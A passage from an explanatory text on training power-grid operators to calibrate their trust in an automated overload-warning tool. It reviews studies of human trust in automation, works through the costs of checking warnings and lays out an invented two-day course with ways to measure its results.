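Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this kind of training on air traffic controllers. In a simulation, the controllers looked for aircraft on conflicting paths using a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when certain aircraft left their planned routes. Before the experiment, one group received a little training about this weakness.

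The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the scenarios where it was weak. They also reported accepting its judgements without question more often in general, which was usually right. Hearing about one weakness apparently did not make them suspicious of the whole tool. But their overall performance was no better. They detected more real conflicts but also saw more that did not exist, so the training may have made them quicker to suspect a conflict.

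Woroch and colleagues found a benefit when people were busy. At a US Federal Aviation Administration research centre, sixteen volunteers new to the job had four minutes to reroute five flights around bad weather while also answering messages and reporting crowded airspace. A tool recommended either one route or three for each flight. Its recommendations usually included the best route in some scenarios and never did in others, depending on the direction of the flights and which of two algorithms the tool was using. The volunteers knew the direction and the algorithm beforehand. Eight of them saw three extra slides explaining the pattern and kept a summary card.

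The two groups scored about the same when there was little other work. When there was a lot, the group with the extra slides scored only a few per cent higher. These volunteers judged the tool more accurately. On a ten-point scale, they gave it 7.2 in the scenarios where it was good and 4.0 where it was poor, while the others gave it 5.5 and 4.8. At the end, the volunteers who saw the extra slides also said they were more likely to use the tool's suggestions.

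After every scenario, the untrained volunteers saw how each possible route would have scored and which ones the tool had recommended. They still rated the tool about the same in its good and bad conditions. The researchers had made the pattern hard to guess, but a real tool's weaknesses may be just as hard to spot, so it is worth telling trainees about them instead of hoping they will notice.

Experienced operators may find it easier to distrust only the part of a system that is unreliable. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which fighter pilots worked with a group of drones and did not let one unreliable drone lower their trust in the others, though it did add to their mental workload. But a pilot can single out one drone, whereas the overload tool looks the same whether or not its model is missing an outage.

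Well-chosen cases can also teach people where a tool is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) had crowd workers solve a small set of questions and draw general lessons from them. An algorithm picked the questions to represent where an AI system did well and badly. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. They may have been more able to begin with, but the result is a reason to ask trainees what they have concluded from a case before moving on.

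Suppose the overload tool's log shows that 50 of its 288 warnings came while a line outage was missing from its model, and that only 10 of those 50 were true. The other 238 warnings, which we can call ordinary, included 180 true ones:

| Condition | Warnings | True | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage is missing from the model | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Ordinary | 238 | 180 | 76% |

With the earlier values for the gain from a true warning (100) and the losses from a false warning (10) and a check (2), operators should check the warnings that come when an outage is missing. This holds whether the check is perfect or makes the errors assumed earlier (rejecting one in ten true warnings and confirming one in 20 false ones). For ordinary warnings, a perfect check is worth only 0.4 units more than acting at once, and the fallible check is worth about 7 units less. Operators should therefore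 act on ordinary warnings at once and check only the others.

When operators have no time to check a warning, they should act on it even if an outage is missing, because a 20 per cent chance of a real overload is still above the 9 per cent threshold. A trainee who learned only that the tool is "unreliable when an outage is missing" might wrongly ignore these warnings.

This method works only if the utility knows the conditions in which the tool is weak and operators can recognise them. If nobody has entered an outage, the tool's screen won't show that the outage is missing. Operators would have to compare the tool's list of lines in service with the control room's outage log. Somebody also has to revise the training material after each update.

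### Showing what the tool gets right

Operators who act on sound warnings seldom find out that the warnings were right, but feedback can show them.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested feedback on 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students judged from the length of vertical bars whether products were intact or faulty. Working unaided, they scored 1.79 on the accuracy measure d', which is about 81 per cent right if both kinds of error are equally common. They then worked with red and green cues from a system that was right either 90 or 70 per cent of the time. In 80 practice trials, all the students learned after each decision whether it had been right. In the next 200 trials, only half the students did.

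Students with the better system scored 2.48 with continued feedback and 2.00 without it, or about 89 and 84 per cent right. Without feedback, their improvement over working alone could have been due to chance. Feedback also made students follow the cues more, although their trust ratings hardly changed. Students with the poorer system did worse than they had alone, even with feedback, because they gave too much weight to cues that were less accurate than they were.

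All the students had received feedback in practice, but those who then stopped receiving it made much less use of the good system. It seems that 80 trials with feedback were not enough to establish the habit of using it, though no group practised without feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the practice helped. For a utility, the result suggests continuing the feedback after the course. Engineers could send each crew a monthly list of the tool's warnings, about 40 in all, with their best estimate of which ones were true.

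After a trainee has acted on a warning in a simulator, the instructor can also rerun the same half-hour without that action, which is impossible on the real grid. If the warning was true, the trainee sees the line overload, and if it was false, the flow stays below the limit. If simulated warnings have the same predictive value as real ones, about two reruns in three would show an overload that the trainee had prevented.

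Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people underuse good systems partly because they feel they should contribute something themselves. They recommend telling operators how competent both they and the system are, and training them to spot situations that are hard for the system but easy for a person. Operators could then contribute usefully, for example by finding outages the system is missing.

### Practising the check

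Operators who can check a warning they doubt have an alternative to dismissing it. When students in the simulated chemical plant could check their alarms, most stopped ignoring them, but those who also had a third task went back to ignoring them. Trainers should therefore have trainees practise checking until they can do it quickly, including in drills where they have other work.

Trainees also need to practise checks that confirm the warning. If every check in class exposes a mistake, they may come to see checking as a formality before rejecting the advice. In a realistic mix of warnings from the overload tool, most checks would end with the trainee shifting generation.

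Some checks that look sensible can't show whether a warning is right. For example, an operator may see that a line now carries 850 megawatts against a limit of 1,000 and conclude that an overload warning is false. But the warning is about the next half-hour, and the flow could still rise by 200 megawatts as the wind picks up. To check the warning properly, the operator needs to consider what will change in that time and whether the tool's model of the grid is right. Trainees could practise on pairs of warnings with the same live flow, only one of which comes true.

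Operators may not have time to check every warning. If each check takes five minutes, an operator with no other duties could check six warnings in half an hour. If ten arrive together in a storm, the operator should first check those affected by a missing outage, then act on any still unchecked when time runs out.

In short, operators should reject a warning from the overload tool only after checking it. This rule does slightly worse on the quietest days, when hardly any warnings are true, but operators then have few warnings and plenty of time to check them.

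### A course for the overload tool

The following invented course combines these methods. It takes a class of 12 operators about eight hours over two days and shows each of them 96 warnings, of which 64 are true:

| Stage | True warnings | False warnings | When trainees learn the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening test | 20 | 10 | At the end of the course |
| Briefing | None | None | Not applicable |
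| Practice cases | 16 | 8 | After each case |
| Storm drill | 8 | 4 | At the debriefing |
| Closing test | 20 | 10 | At the end of the course |

The opening test comes before the briefing so that the trainer knows how much the operators trusted the tool when they arrived. Both tests use recorded warnings from the utility's log and the grid data operators had at the time. Ten of the 30 warnings in each test leave no time for a check. Every case starts with a warning, so the tests leave out quiet half-hours and can show the tool's real predictive value without making overloads seem common. Half the class takes the two tests in the opposite order.

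At the briefing, each trainee receives a card with the tool's record:

- In the last seven months the tool gave 288 warnings, of which 190 were true. It missed 10 overloads.
- When an outage was missing from its model, 10 of 50 warnings were true. Otherwise, 180 of 238 were.
- Check a warning if an outage is missing or something looks wrong. If you can't check it in time, act on it.

The instructor explains why outages can be missing and shows trainees how to find them. The instructor also tells trainees that the cases match the tool's real record and that the instructor chose their order.

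Twenty of the 24 practice cases are ordinary warnings, and 15 of those are true. In the other four, an outage is missing, and one of those warnings is true. The first four cases and the last three are sound warnings. Before each answer, trainees write down why they accept or reject the warning, and then they watch the half-hour run without any action. One of the true warnings looks doubtful, so some trainees will probably reject it and see what happens.

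The storm drill has trainees use the same skills under pressure, with telephone calls, other alarms and too little time to check everything. It also includes one overload that the tool misses. At the debriefing, the instructor tells the class that the miss was staged, and that in real work the tool misses an overload in only about one of every 970 half-hours when it is silent.

### Which choices rest on evidence?

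The briefing on missing outages has the strongest support, because controllers and novices both benefited from hearing where a tool was weak. But the novices benefited only under heavy workload, and that result comes from two groups of eight. The chemical-plant and French school experiments also support giving trainees something to check against.

The evidence for starting with sound warnings is mixed. The emergency-vehicle experiment and the computer model of trust suggest that early failures do extra harm, but the Berlin students who encountered an early failure checked more thoroughly. The course puts sound warnings first because ignoring a true overload warning costs ten times as much as acting on a false one. For a tool whose wrong advice is dangerous, showing failures first might be better.

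Staging only one miss is based on the small Berlin experiment, in which one miss seemed to teach students as much as two. Ending the training with correct warnings is based on the farm-vehicle experiment, in which recent errors lowered trust ratings most.

The rest is mostly judgement. Arithmetic supports the two-to-one mix of true and false warnings, which prepares operators for what they will meet at work, but an experiment might find that they need to see more failures to recognise them. The reruns build on what Wiczorek and Meyer found about simple messages such as "you were right", but they give much richer feedback, which may or may not work better. The number of cases is a compromise between what trainees need and the simulator time a utility will pay for. It is also unclear how soon operators would need a refresher, so the trainer should repeat the test with new cases after six months.

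### What to measure afterwards

The trainer should count both kinds of error in the two tests, and report the cases without time for a check on their own. Suppose the class of 12 gets these results:

| | Opening test | Closing test |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings rejected (of 240) | 24 | 36 |
| False warnings accepted (of 120) | 72 | 36 |
| Correct decisions (of 360) | 264 (73%) | 288 (80%) |

The class made more correct decisions after the course, but the same change in behavior at work would make operators worse at using the tool. Over seven months, they would ignore about 9 or 10 more true warnings, costing 950 units, and act on about 29 fewer false ones, saving 290.

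To break even, the class could have rejected at most about 28 true warnings, up from 24 before. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the utility would need results from roughly 25 such classes to detect it reliably, so one class can reveal only severe overshoot. If the number of rejected true warnings rises in class after class, the trainer should first cut the false warnings in the practice cases, since operators gain little from learning to catch them with this tool.
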